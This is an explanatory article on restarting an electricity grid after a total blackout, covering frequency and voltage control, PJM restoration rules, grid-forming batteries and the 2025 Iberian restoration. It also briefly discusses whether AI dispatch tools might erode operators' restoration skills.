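# Restarting a power grid after a total blackout, and whether AI in the control room would erode the skill

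## What a total blackout is and who ends it

A total blackout is the shutdown of an entire electricity grid. Every power station has disconnected, the transmission lines carry no power, and only places with a battery or a private generator still have electricity. Besides repairing whatever went wrong, people have to start a generator without power from any outside network, use its output to start other generators, and reconnect customers a few at a time so that the restored part of the grid doesn't fail again. Engineers call this process a black start. A generator or battery that can start this way is called a black start unit or, in North American rules, a Blackstart Resource.

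Much of the planning for restarting a grid goes back to 9 November 1965, when automatic controls disconnected a line between New York State and Ontario and the disturbance spread. Within 20 minutes, 30 million customers had lost power, some for 13 hours. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, says the main difficulty for many companies that night was restarting power stations that had no electricity themselves. The official inquiry found that "little thought had been given in many instances" to this possibility.

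### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The rotating generators on a grid all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls. If customers draw less, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. The *Reliability Primer* (2024) of FERC, the US energy regulator, compares frequency to the water level in a tank with a tap running in and a drain running out.

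Because the whole grid shares one frequency, it dips from Miami to Toronto when a large generator fails in Kentucky. Speed controllers called governors on the other generators respond within a fraction of a second by letting more steam or water into the turbines. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect groups of customers to keep power on for the rest. These responses leave a comfortable margin on a continental grid with thousands of generators, but on a restarted grid with one or two, reconnecting a single town can move the frequency a long way.

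Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment, differs from place to place. Low voltage damages motors and can make the grid collapse, while excessive voltage breaks through insulation and causes arcs. Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, while Portugal allows only 420.

Voltage rises or falls mostly because of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains it using two common components. A coil, such as the winding of a motor, stores energy in a magnetic field and gives it back twice in every cycle. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, but at the opposite moments, so one takes energy when the other releases it. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is the size of this back-and-forth. By convention, coils "consume" reactive power,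 which lowers the voltage, and capacitors "produce" it, which raises the voltage. The FERC primer illustrates this with three people moving a heavy ball across a slope. Two push it forward, while the third adds nothing to its progress but is needed to stop it from rolling downhill.

Reactive power also travels badly. For a line with voltage V<sub>s</sub> at the sending end and V<sub>r</sub> at the receiving end, Bialek gives the approximation

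Q ≈ V<sub>r</sub>(V<sub>s</sub> − V<sub>r</sub>) / X

where Q is the reactive power delivered and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, which grows with length. The two voltages may differ by only a few per cent, so a long line can deliver very little, and somebody has to control voltage close to where the trouble is. The line itself takes part in this. Heavily loaded, it behaves like a coil and lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded, it behaves like a capacitor and raises it, and the first lines that a system operator energises after a blackout carry almost no load at all.

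### How a grid dies, and why it stays dead

Lines and generators have relays that disconnect them when current, voltage or frequency leaves a safe range. Grid companies plan for this using the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single generator or line. After such a loss, the system operators have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. A cascade begins when the next loss comes before they have done this, or when several losses come together. Each disconnection shifts load onto equipment that is still running, and some of that disconnects too. Rising voltage drove the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025. According to Bialek, the blackout was complete less than a minute and a half after the first plants disconnected.

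The relays are there to protect the equipment, and they usually do. Unless a storm or an attack caused the blackout, a grid after a cascade is shut down but largely undamaged.

Restarting a grid is hard because most power stations need a lot of electricity before they can produce any. A coal plant needs it to run the conveyors and pulverisers that prepare its fuel, the fans that feed air to the boiler, the cooling water pumps and the controls. Most conventional generators also need a current to create their magnetic field, a process called excitation, and can't generate electricity without it. The grid normally supplies all of this power.

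According to Gracia and colleagues, a nuclear or other steam plant needs 7 to 8% of its rated output to start up, compared with 1.5 to 2% for a gas turbine and 0.5 to 1% for a hydroelectric plant. A 600-megawatt coal unit would need more than 40 megawatts before it delivered any power, while a hydroelectric plant of the same size would need 3 to 6. A hydro plant can often start its first unit with its own emergency diesel generator. This is why hydro turbines made up about 40% of the units that US companies kept and tested for black start, though hydropower was only about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. Nuclear plants have large emergency generators on site, but must keep them in reserve for reactor safety.

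A neighbouring grid that still has power can supply start-up power in place of a black start unit. After the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada, grid companies generally got their start-up power this way, though they could not have counted on it beforehand.

### The control room and the people outside it

The system operator, who works shifts in a grid control room, directs all this. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings measurements of voltage, flow and switch positions into the room and carries the operator's switching commands out to the substations. The energy management system, the main software in the room, uses the measurements to estimate the state of the network and to support dispatch, the choice of which generators run and at what output. Operators also have telephones and radio, which they normally use to coordinate with power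 stations and neighbouring control rooms. After a blackout, these may be the only way to find out what has happened at a substation.

In North America, the system operators who lead a restoration are employed by a transmission operator, the company or agency responsible for a local transmission network. FERC counts about 174 transmission operators in the United States. Reliability coordinators rank above them. They monitor a wider area, approve the transmission operators' restoration plans and have the authority to give orders in an emergency. The eastern grid has 13 reliability coordinators, the western grid has two and Texas has one. The arrangement is simpler in Great Britain, where one organisation, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), directs restoration for the whole country.

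Control room operators rely on other people to carry out much of the restart. Plant crews start the generators, after checking that they have the staff, fuel and procedures to do so without the grid. Distribution companies run the lower-voltage networks that most customers connect to, so a system operator who needs a certain amount of demand must ask them to connect it. If anyone doubts the SCADA readings, field crews drive to the important substations, read the gauges, report the numbers to the control room and work the circuit breakers as instructed. Gracia and colleagues also describe a team of engineers who support the operators by studying every planned switching step beforehand and then checking that the grid responded as expected.

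### Ordinary days and the rare one

Much of the work of running a live grid already happens without a human decision. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of training slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), divides this work by speed. Within seconds, automatic controls at the equipment respond to local frequency and voltage. Over minutes, slower controls change generator output or switch lines in and out, often with manual action by an operator. Some of this slower work is also automatic. A central computer can continuously adjust generators to hold the frequency steady, and the order in which plants run depends mainly on their costs or bids.

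After a blackout, the governors and voltage regulators on each machine still work, but most of the operators' job changes. Cost stops mattering, and they try to shorten the outage safely. They may not know which circuit breakers are open. Protective relays are tuned for a steady grid, so frequency swings can cause them to disconnect a newly started generator and undo an hour's work. Gracia and colleagues expect operators to keep revising the restoration plan as the weather, the damage and the progress of neighbouring companies change. The operators have to decide what to try next with incomplete information, and have probably never done this outside a simulator.

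Bell (2025), in *Ensuring Resilience*, estimates that major outages, those that black out a large region or a whole country, happen once or twice a year on average somewhere in the world. This expert estimate has no published count behind it, and 2025 alone seems to have exceeded it. For that year, *Electricity 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists national or nearly national blackouts in Spain and Portugal, in Chile, in Iraq, and twice in Cuba. The total depends on how large an outage must be to count.

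A total blackout is much rarer for any one control room than the world figure suggests. Gracia and colleagues count six major blackouts in all of North America between 1965 and 2019. Great Britain has never had a total shutdown, so NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework* (2024) relies on probabilistic modelling to estimate how fast the country could recover. Most system operators will probably retire without restarting a grid. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) nonetheless rates the impact of a national power outage as catastrophic, with water, communications and fuel distribution failing soon after the power goes out.

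### Replace, weaken or help

Grid companies are bringing in AI-assisted dispatch, software that uses machine learning or language models to forecast, recommend or carry out actions in running the grid. Engineers are also developing restoration planning software, which computes the order in which to restart generators, energise lines and reconnect customers. If AI takes over more of daily operation and restoration planning, will people still be able to restart a grid, a skill they seldom use? Discussions of this question tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence.

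One possibility is that AI may replace the restorer. Research on this exists, mostly for local networks. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of black start on distribution grids, covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a good restoration sequence by maximising a reward defined by its designers. To show that it could replace the restorer, such a program would have to cope with a real dead grid, including missing measurements and switches that don't respond to commands, because a good score on a model network is much weaker evidence.

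AI may also help the engineers who restore the grid. NESO is developing a Restoration Decision Support Tool that suggests restoration routes to its control engineers, raises alarms and keeps a log of decisions, while the engineers remain in charge. The evidence to look for is a comparison of how the same people handle the same simulated blackout with and without the tool.

The claim that years of using AI may weaken operators' ability to restart a grid rests on two effects known from other fields. Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An operator who no longer judges voltages or plans switching in daily work might be worse at both when the software is down. One objection is that daily work never taught anyone to restart a grid. If the skill comes almost entirely from drills,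 using AI in daily dispatch would erode less of it, and keeping the skill would depend on whether the drills continue and whether operators do them unaided. The strength of the claim therefore depends largely on how much of an operator's restoration judgment comes from daily work and how much from drills, which needs to be measured.

More than one of the claims can be true. A tool could speed up a restoration this winter and, after ten years of use, leave operators unable to manage without it. Partial replacement may be the most awkward case, because software would handle most restarts and people would still have to handle the worst ones, with little practice.

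## How a dead grid is restarted, step by step

Operators restart a grid in much the same order everywhere. They find out what is dead and what is undamaged, open circuit breakers to split the network into manageable pieces, and start a black start unit. They then energise a cranking path, the lines and transformers that carry power to the next plant. Once that plant is running, they reconnect customers in load blocks, groups that are each reconnected in one switching step. The result is an island, a part of the grid running on its own. Operators enlarge it, join it to other islands and finally return the grid to its normal controls.

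PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 US states, sets out this sequence in its Manual 36 (2026). Local transmission companies restart their own areas from plans approved in advance, and PJM directs the work on lines of 500 kilovolts and above. Operators have very little room for error when they restart from a small generator.

### Finding out what still works

Operators first check that they can talk to the power stations, the substations and the neighbouring control rooms. They should expect less help than usual from their software, according to PJM's training slides, *System Restoration* (2020). The collapse sets off a flood of alarms, and the state estimator in the energy management system can't run on a dead grid.

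Circuit breaker positions also don't reliably show which equipment is damaged. An open breaker may have disconnected a damaged line, or it may have opened because power swung through a healthy line during the collapse. A closed breaker may be connected to equipment that failed after the power went out. To find out, crews inspect the substations and engineers read the fault recorders.

Frequency meters are more helpful. In one exercise, PJM gives trainees four readings from different parts of a company's area: 60.15, 60.15, 59.73 and 0 hertz. The matching pair probably comes from one live system. The 59.73 comes from a separate island with more load than its generators can supply, and the zero comes from a dead area. Any generator still running is valuable, so PJM gives it priority when reconnecting customers, to keep its output steady.

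### Opening breakers and starting the first unit

Operators can open every breaker at the dead substations before they begin. Equipment then stays dead until someone closes a breaker, which makes it hard to connect a town by accident. But each breaker operation uses some of the energy stored in compressed air, springs or the station battery. Operators can instead open only the breakers that must be open for the restart. This saves energy and time, but they have to keep track of the boundary between live and dead equipment for hours, and one breaker mistakenly left closed can overload the first generator.

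The stored energy also runs down by itself. PJM requires substation batteries to last at least eight hours. Breakers insulated with sulphur hexafluoride gas need heaters, and the breakers normally stop working one to six hours after the heaters lose power. PJM warns that in cold weather this may take only 30 minutes.

Meanwhile, the crew at the black start unit uses a diesel generator or a battery to start it, then connects it to a dead busbar, the set of conductors that joins a substation's circuits. A small gas turbine can be running within ten minutes. PJM allows its black start units up to three hours from the request.

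### Why an empty line raises the voltage

The first line out of the plant carries almost no load, so it behaves like a capacitor and produces reactive power. The amount is

Q = ωCV²

where ω is 2π times the frequency, C is the capacitance of the whole line and V is the voltage between its phases. A 400-kilovolt overhead line has a capacitance of about 11.5 nanofarads per kilometre. A line 100 km long therefore has 1.15 microfarads, and at 50 hertz

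Q = 314 × (1.15 × 10⁻⁶) × (400,000)² ≈ 58 Mvar

PJM uses a planning figure of 1.7 Mvar per mile for its 500-kilovolt lines, which scales to about 56 Mvar per 100 kilometers at 400 kilovolts and 50 hertz.

The generator has to absorb this reactive power by weakening its rotor's magnetic field. If the field becomes too weak, the rotor can slip out of step. PJM's rule of thumb is that 30 MW of generating capacity can absorb about 2 Mvar, so a 200 MW unit could absorb about 13 Mvar, less than a quarter of the 58 Mvar the line produces. The rule includes a twofold safety margin and some machines can absorb considerably more, but 58 Mvar is still a lot for one unit of this size.

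Any reactive power the generator can't absorb raises the voltage, most of all at the far end of the line. As Bialek's formula implies, reactive power flows towards the lower voltage. On an empty line it flows back towards the generator, so the far end must be at the higher voltage. Engineers call this the Ferranti effect. With a typical line inductance of 1 millihenry per kilometre, the voltage at the far end of a 100 km line is about 0.6% higher than at the near end. At 300 km the difference is about 5%, because the rise grows roughly with the square of the length.

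Operators have several remedies. They can switch in a shunt reactor, a large coil between the line and earth that consumes reactive power. A 58 Mvar reactor would consume all the reactive power the example line produces. Operators also leave capacitor banks disconnected, which PJM does until about 40% of the load is back. They can also start with a low voltage. Reactive power depends on the square of the voltage, so a 5% lower voltage cuts reactive power by about 10%. PJM energises its 500-kilovolt lines at 475 kilovolts or below.

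Often the best remedy is to use a different route. A 230-kilovolt line of the same length produces only about 19 Mvar, by PJM's figures. At 345 kilovolts, underground cable produces 15 to 30 Mvar per mile, compared with 0.8 for overhead line.

Reconnecting customers helps as well, because their motors and transformers consume reactive power. When PJM has no detailed study, it calls for 30 MW of generating capacity and 20 MW of load for every mile of 500-kilovolt line it energises, and at least 600 MW of generation close by. A 100 km line would need roughly 1,900 MW of capacity and 1,200 MW of load, so the highest-voltage lines have to be energised later. Transmission operators reconnect some customers early because they need the load to control voltage and frequency, and the North American *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires them to verify where they need it and how much.

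### Transformers

Switching on a transformer causes a separate problem. The magnetic flux in its core lags the voltage by a quarter of a cycle. If the breaker closes at the wrong instant, the flux can swing to nearly twice its normal peak, on top of any magnetism the core kept from before the blackout. The core then saturates, meaning it can hold hardly any more flux, and the winding draws a very large inrush current. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids*, a 2025 paper on restarting local networks, treats this current as a reason protection may operate wrongly. On a restarting grid, that could disconnect a healthy transformer or the generator supplying it.

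The surge is small relative to a large grid but not to a single generator. In a live trial at Chapelcross in Scotland, NESO tested whether a 60 MVA biomass plant could energise the network up to 400 kilovolts through a transformer rated at 240 MVA. Engineers can reduce the surge by closing the switch at the peak of the voltage wave, when the flux would naturally be zero, or by putting a resistor in the circuit for the first moments. PJM also energises its largest lines and transformers separately, because a saturated core distorts the current and can cause dangerous overvoltages on a line connected to it.

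### Starting the next plant

With the path alive, the operator can send start-up power to a plant that can't start alone. How soon it will give anything back depends on its type, and PJM trains its operators with these figures:

| Type of plant | Time to return |
|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | Quick, without an outside supply |
| Small gas turbine | About 10 minutes |
| Large gas turbine | Up to 1 hour |
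| Steam, drum boiler | 1 to 20 hours |
| Steam, supercritical boiler | 4 to 20 hours |
| Nuclear | At least 24 hours, probably 48 or longer |

Restart times for steam plants vary widely, mostly because of temperature. A boiler that was hot when the grid failed can return much sooner than a cold one, but only for a limited time. Without power, fuel oil thickens and bearings can be damaged. A hot turbine shaft bends under its own weight unless a motor keeps turning it slowly. A short delay in sending power to the plant can therefore postpone its return by much longer. PJM gives priority to hot units that can return within four hours, and then to units that regulate frequency well.

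A steam unit also has a minimum output below which it doesn't run steadily. If the minimum is 80 MW, the operator has to give it 80 MW of demand soon after it connects, either by reconnecting customers or by shifting load from the generators already running. This is difficult because the operator has to reconnect customers in small blocks.

Nuclear plants need outside power early in the restart but don't supply any until late. PJM aims to restore outside power to every nuclear station within four hours so that the station can stay safely shut down, whether or not it was running before the blackout. To restart, a plant generally needs at least two independent outside supplies, a stable frequency, and a grid whose voltage would hold up if the plant disconnected again. The plant's own staff decide when it meets these conditions. US start-up checklists don't permit a hot restart.

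### How large a block the generator can take

When a block of load is connected, the generator slows down until its governor responds, but the governor doesn't fully restore the frequency. The remaining drop depends on a governor setting called droop. With a 5% droop, going from no output to full output lowers the frequency by 5%. The inertia constant, H, expresses the energy stored in the spinning machine as the number of seconds that energy could supply the machine's full rated output.

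Take a 200 MW unit (treated here as 200 MVA) with 5% droop and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, alone on a 50-hertz island. For a load block ΔP, a unit output P and a rating S,

steady drop = droop × (ΔP/P) × 50

initial rate of fall = ΔP × 50 / (2HS)

The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% loss of speed releases about 2% of the energy.

| Load block | Share of the unit's rating | Steady drop | Initial rate of fall |
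|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5% | 0.125 Hz | 0.31 Hz per second |
| 30 MW | 15% | 0.375 Hz | 0.94 Hz per second |

A steady drop of 0.375 hertz looks tolerable, but the danger is in the first seconds after the load is connected, before the turbine responds. If the turbine added no power for two seconds, a 10 MW block would lower the island's frequency by about 0.6 hertz and a 30 MW block by about 1.9 hertz.

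PJM tells its operators never to reconnect load greater than 5% of the generating capacity that is running and synchronised. For the 200 MW example unit, that limit is 10 MW, so the 30 MW block is three times too large. Manual 36 also lists the largest sudden load that different machines can pick up without the frequency falling below a safe level: 5% of the rating for a steam unit, 15% for hydro and 25% for a gas turbine. By those figures, 30 MW would be too much for a 200 MW steam unit, at the limit for a hydro unit of the same size and acceptable for a gas turbine. PJM uses these percentages to calculate emergency reserves, so they are closer to what the island can survive than to what an operator should connect on purpose.

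Operators can add a larger block of load if they raise the frequency first. An exercise in PJM's student guide *System Restoration* (2025) has an island with 1,500 MW of synchronised generators running at 59.9 hertz. The 5% rule allows a block of 75 MW, which would lower the frequency by 0.15 hertz to 59.75. But PJM advises in its slides that operators add large blocks only if the frequency can stay at 59.9 or above. The operator should therefore raise the frequency to 60.05 hertz before closing the breaker, or choose a smaller block.

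Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2026), in *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics*, show what happens when a plan ignores these transients. They computed a restoration order for a small model grid with 200 MVA generators. When they checked only whether the generators had enough capacity, the best order put three blocks of about 42 MW on the first generator, and in simulation the frequency fell more than 2 hertz below normal. When they also accounted for frequency, the order changed to three 30 MW blocks, followed by a second generator. The 30 MW blocks were acceptable partly because the island started about 1 hertz high and the permitted range was wide, from 48 to 51.5 hertz. The model leaves out voltage and reactive power, which operators must also control.

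Real operators have been more cautious than in this model. In April 2025, Portuguese operators started with blocks of about 5 MW, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*.

### Loads that come back larger, and solar panels that come back alone

A block of load usually draws more power when an operator reconnects it than it did before the blackout. Normally the refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners in a district run at different times. After hours without power, they have all drifted from their set temperatures, so they switch on together when power returns. Engineers call the extra demand cold load pickup.

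According to PJM, the first surge of current can reach ten times normal as motors start. Within two to four seconds it falls to about double, and it can stay at 150 to 200% of normal for as long as 30 minutes. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* gives a range of minutes to hours for this second phase. On the example unit, a district that used to take 10 MW might now take 20 and lower the frequency by 0.25 hertz instead of 0.125. An operator who wants to add 10 MW should look for a district that normally takes between 5 and 7. When the district's demand later falls, someone has to turn the generator down to match.

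Rooftop solar has the opposite effect. After a blackout, small solar inverters typically wait until the voltage and frequency have been normal for a few minutes, then start feeding in power automatically. Operators don't control this and often can't see it directly. Suppose an operator reconnects a district with 20 MW of demand and 30 MW of solar panels on a sunny day. At first the generator supplies all 20 MW. A few minutes later the panels return, and the district has 10 MW more than it can use. If the island has no other load, the surplus drives the generator as a motor, and the generator's protection disconnects it.

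Operators can keep the panels off by running the island above the normal 50 hertz. Virginillo and colleagues cite a plan by Elia, the Belgian grid company, to hold the grid at 51 hertz in the early stages. INESC TEC describes European recommendations under which generating plants reduce their output once the frequency passes 50.2 hertz. Running at a higher frequency leaves less margin before generators disconnect automatically at 51.5 hertz. If the example unit were running at 51 hertz, a sudden loss of 40 MW of load would raise the frequency to that limit.

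### Growing the island

Each generator that joins makes the island easier to run. With two of the example units running instead of one, connecting a 10 MW block of load makes the frequency fall half as far and half as fast. But the operator now has to consider the risk of losing one of the units.

If a generator fails, the others must suddenly pick up its load, so PJM doesn't let any unit carry more than the rest of the island could take over. In an island with two 200 MW hydro units, for example, each can pick up 15% of its rating, or 30 MW, so neither should carry more than 30 MW. The island can then safely supply only 60 MW of demand, despite having 400 MW of capacity. Steam units make this limit harder to meet, because a unit's minimum stable output may be more than the others could pick up.

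The limit relaxes as the island grows. PJM gives the example of an island with 300 MW of steam units, 400 MW of gas turbines and 100 MW of hydro, which can pick up 15, 100 and 15 MW respectively, or 130 MW in total. If the largest likely loss is a 100 MW steam unit, its 5 MW share is lost too, and the remaining 125 MW is enough to cover the failure.

Customers on automatic low-frequency relays can add to this reserve because the relays disconnect them within a fraction of a second. PJM counts these customers for at most half of the reserve and advises operators not to reconnect them early in the restart. A small island's frequency swings so much that the relays would repeatedly disconnect customers, and disconnecting too much load at once sends the frequency too high.

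Sometimes the operator has to disconnect people who have just got their power back. The PJM student guide describes an island with 900 MW of load at 59.48 hertz and falling, which is below PJM's threshold for action of 59.5 hertz. PJM's rule of thumb is that shedding 6% of the load raises the frequency by 1 hertz, so the operator would have to shed about 28 MW to return to 60 hertz.

### Several islands or a live neighbour

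Operators with no outside help must rebuild the grid from the bottom up. They can start several islands at once, so that the failure of one doesn't end the attempt and important places in different areas get power early. Small islands are less stable, though, and each needs its own crew to balance it. Building a single core island gives stability sooner and lets operators reconnect larger blocks of load. But if the core fails, they start again from nothing, and distant substations may run out of battery before power reaches them. In its training material, PJM says it expects the core island to be quicker overall, but it gives no measured restoration times to support this.

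Power from a live neighbouring grid removes most of the frequency problem. If the neighbour has 20,000 MW of generators with the same 5% droop, a 30 MW block lowers the frequency by less than 0.004 hertz. The operator can send start-up power to many plants at once and has no islands to join. Voltage control becomes harder, because this top-down method usually begins by energising long, empty transmission lines. The method also depends on the neighbour having power to spare.

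PJM tells its companies to connect to the rest of the eastern grid as soon as they can, but requires each to have a plan that works without any neighbour. It draws this lesson from the 2003 blackout, even though most companies got outside power that night. If outside power arrives partway through a restart, operators can combine the two methods, building islands inside the dead area while bringing power in from its edge.

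### Synchronising and returning to normal

Before operators close a breaker to join two live islands, they have to synchronise them by matching their voltage, frequency and phase (the position of each alternating voltage within its cycle). If the phases are far apart when the breaker closes, a sudden, large surge of power pulls the generators towards the same phase. This surge can damage equipment and black out one or both islands.

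Operators adjust the smaller island to match the larger one, because it responds to smaller changes in generation. At the substation where the islands will meet, someone reads a synchroscope, a dial whose needle shows the phase difference. The needle should turn slowly in the "fast" direction, and the breaker should close as the difference reaches zero. A synchro-check relay stops the breaker from closing if the difference is too large, typically above about 20 degrees, but it doesn't adjust anything.

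If the islands differ by 0.05 hertz, the needle goes round once every 20 seconds and stays within 20 degrees of zero for a little over two seconds, which is all the time available. At a difference of 0.1 hertz, this falls to about one second.

Both islands should be stable before operators connect them. PJM warns that connecting a small stable island to a small unstable one will probably produce a larger unstable one. After the connection, the company with the most generating capacity controls the frequency, while the others keep the flow on the lines to their neighbours (tie lines) at an agreed value. Operators then close more tie lines so that a single failure won't split the area again.

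PJM returns the grid to normal operation gradually. It first takes over balancing supply and demand by telling each company how much to change its generation, and later moves to automatic control as reliable measurements return. It brings back the electricity market and cost-based dispatch only when the system is largely restored.

### What grid-forming batteries change

Most batteries and solar plants use grid-following inverters, which measure the voltage already on the grid and feed in current to match. They can't do this on a dead grid because there is no voltage to measure. A grid-forming inverter creates the voltage and frequency itself, so a battery connected through one can be a black start unit.

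A battery can make the first steps much faster. Sungrow, a Chinese manufacturer, established a working voltage within 19 seconds at its own 30 MW test site, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Sungrow’s grid-forming PCS achieves 19-second black start*. A battery also has no minimum output and can absorb surplus solar power while it has room to charge.

The inverter can also raise the voltage gradually, which avoids much of the inrush current when it energises a transformer. Limiting this current matters because inverters tolerate less excess current than rotating generators. *Accelerated Transformer Energization Sequence for Inverter Based Resources in Black-Start Procedures* (2025) proposes a quicker version, in which the inverter controls the core's magnetic flux to prevent the harmful offset.

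Reactive power is a harder limit. The *Stage 5 Interim report* from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, summarises earlier simulations in which grid-forming batteries performed better than conventional generators in a black start, but their main weakness was a shortage of reactive power. An inverter rated at 60 MVA that had to absorb all 58 Mvar from the 100 km line would have only about 15 MW left for start-up power and customers. The battery still needs shunt reactors or a lower-voltage route.

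Batteries also run out. *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems* (2025) compared them with fuel cells on a model grid of ten generators, and the fuel cells did better because a pipeline kept supplying them. For a sense of scale, *Experience with commercial stability service provision* (2026) describes Blackhillock, a Scottish battery that can deliver 200 MW and stores 400 MWh, though it provides stability services rather than black start. PJM generally wants a black start unit to have fuel for 16 hours. Over that time, 400 MWh would supply a steady 25 MW, which could start a hydro station or a gas turbine but not a large coal plant.

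Real tests have so far been fairly small. NESO's *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023) records a test at Redhouse in Scotland, where engineers ran an 11.6 MVA battery with a diesel generator and switched 2.5 MW of load on and off. That is more than a fifth of the battery's rating in one step, far above PJM's 5%, though the diesel generator shared the load. *Battery energy storage systems BESS for grid applications and black start capability* (2026) describes a battery and solar plant restoring a substation on the transmission network, and reports a stable response if engineers tune the controls suitably. CSIRO is preparing a plan to test such batteries on Australia's real network before anyone buys them for this purpose. The evidence is good enough to expect a quicker and gentler start, but restoring one substation is much easier than restoring a region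 with cold loads, damaged lines and several islands to join.

### The decisions left to people

A computer can do all of these calculations instantly. Much of the difficulty is in the numbers that go into them, such as what a district will draw after six hours without power, and in choices between needs that compete. When the grid doesn't match the conditions that engineers studied in advance, PJM tells its operators to use "professional judgment" and change the plan. They have to decide:

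- What to trust. The screen may show a line as available when it is damaged. Sending a crew to look takes time, and the substation batteries are running down.
- What to energise next. A hot steam plant, a nuclear station, a substation with a weak battery and a hospital may all need the same few megawatts.
- How large a block to add. The 5% rule sets a ceiling, but the operator has to estimate how much the cold load will exceed its usual size and how much solar power will return behind it.
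- When to wait. Letting the frequency settle or a cold load shrink makes the next step safer. It also uses up time in which a boiler could have restarted hot.
- When to abandon the plan. The black start unit may fail, the cranking path may turn out to be damaged, or a neighbour may offer power halfway through. An operator may also have to disconnect customers, or let a small island go, to save the rest.

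## The restoration of Spain and Portugal in April 2025

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Over the next day, operators restarted both grids using most of the methods described in the previous section: they used black starts, drew power from live neighbours and joined islands.

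ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a 472-page final report in March 2026. The panel's two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian companies that the blackout had not affected, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Its members also included staff of Red Eléctrica and REN, which run the Spanish and Portuguese transmission grids. A separate Spanish government inquiry published its *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* in June 2025. Times below are in Spanish time, an hour ahead of Portuguese time.

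### The collapse

The grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage climbed quickly in south-west Spain, and generators there disconnected. They had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, lists several weaknesses that combined to allow this. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Spain lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in about 80 seconds. Frequency then fell, the peninsula slipped out of step with the rest of Europe, and the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Relays automatically disconnected customers, as designed, but this corrects a shortage of generation and couldn't stop a cascade driven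 by voltage. According to the Spanish inquiry, disconnecting customers may have made things worse, because it left the lines more lightly loaded.

### From 12:33 to the next afternoon

The times in this table come mostly from the inquiry and from the timeline in ENTSO-E (2025). The times of the Portuguese black start requests come from PAC World, and the number of Spanish islands comes from Power Peak Digest, both trade publications.

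| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 and 12:43 | REN asks its two black start plants to start |
| 12:44 | France energises a line to Hernani, in the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco energises a line to southern Spain |
| 13:07 | Spain reconnects its first customers, 31 MW at Irun |
| 13:35 | France energises a line to Vic, in Catalonia |
| 14:34 | Operators restart the southern island after an unexpected disconnection |
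| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants confirm that they have outside power |
| 15:14 | The first thermal unit connects in Spain |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black start plants succeed |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Spanish operators join their main islands |
| 18:36 | The first tie line between Spain and Portugal goes live |
| 00:22 | REN finishes restoring the Portuguese transmission grid |
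| About 04:00 | Red Eléctrica finishes restoring the Spanish transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |
| 14:36 | Spain moves from a state of emergency to a state of alert |

Every transmission substation in Spain was live again about 16 hours after the collapse, which is the recovery time usually given for the blackout, but some customers were still without power. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), 99.95% of demand was not restored until 07:00, after eighteen and a half hours. The last distribution company to report a full recovery did so at 12:55 that afternoon, more than 24 hours after the collapse.

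Operators took ten or eleven hours to restore about half of Spain's demand, reaching that point at 22:30 according to the inquiry's summary or 23:32 according to its chronology. They reconnected nearly all the rest in the next eight hours. Much of the early delay probably came from waiting for power stations to connect. Spain had one thermal unit connected at 15:14, 13 at 21:20, 21 at 23:32 and 31 by 03:09.

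For most of that day, operators also worked without the shared automatic control system that normally adjusts Spain's generators continuously to balance the grid. Red Eléctrica restarted it at 00:06 with one participant, and other companies joined over the following hours. Until then, people presumably had to make these adjustments by instructing power stations.

Operators restored outside power to nuclear plants early in the sequence, as in PJM's plans. All of the nuclear plants had it within two hours and 13 minutes of the collapse, well inside PJM's four-hour target. By 13:31, operators had created an island around Ribarroja, a hydroelectric station on the Ebro, to supply another plant's auxiliary equipment.

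### Spain had live neighbours and Portugal didn't

Red Eléctrica's strategy combined power from France and Morocco with black starts at Spanish hydroelectric plants. The foreign power came first. Spain had a live line from France 11 minutes after the collapse, and within about an hour it had power at both ends of the Pyrenees and 100 MW of support from Morocco. Operators built three main islands from these points, in the Basque Country, Catalonia and the south. They started others from hydroelectric plants and later joined them to the main three.

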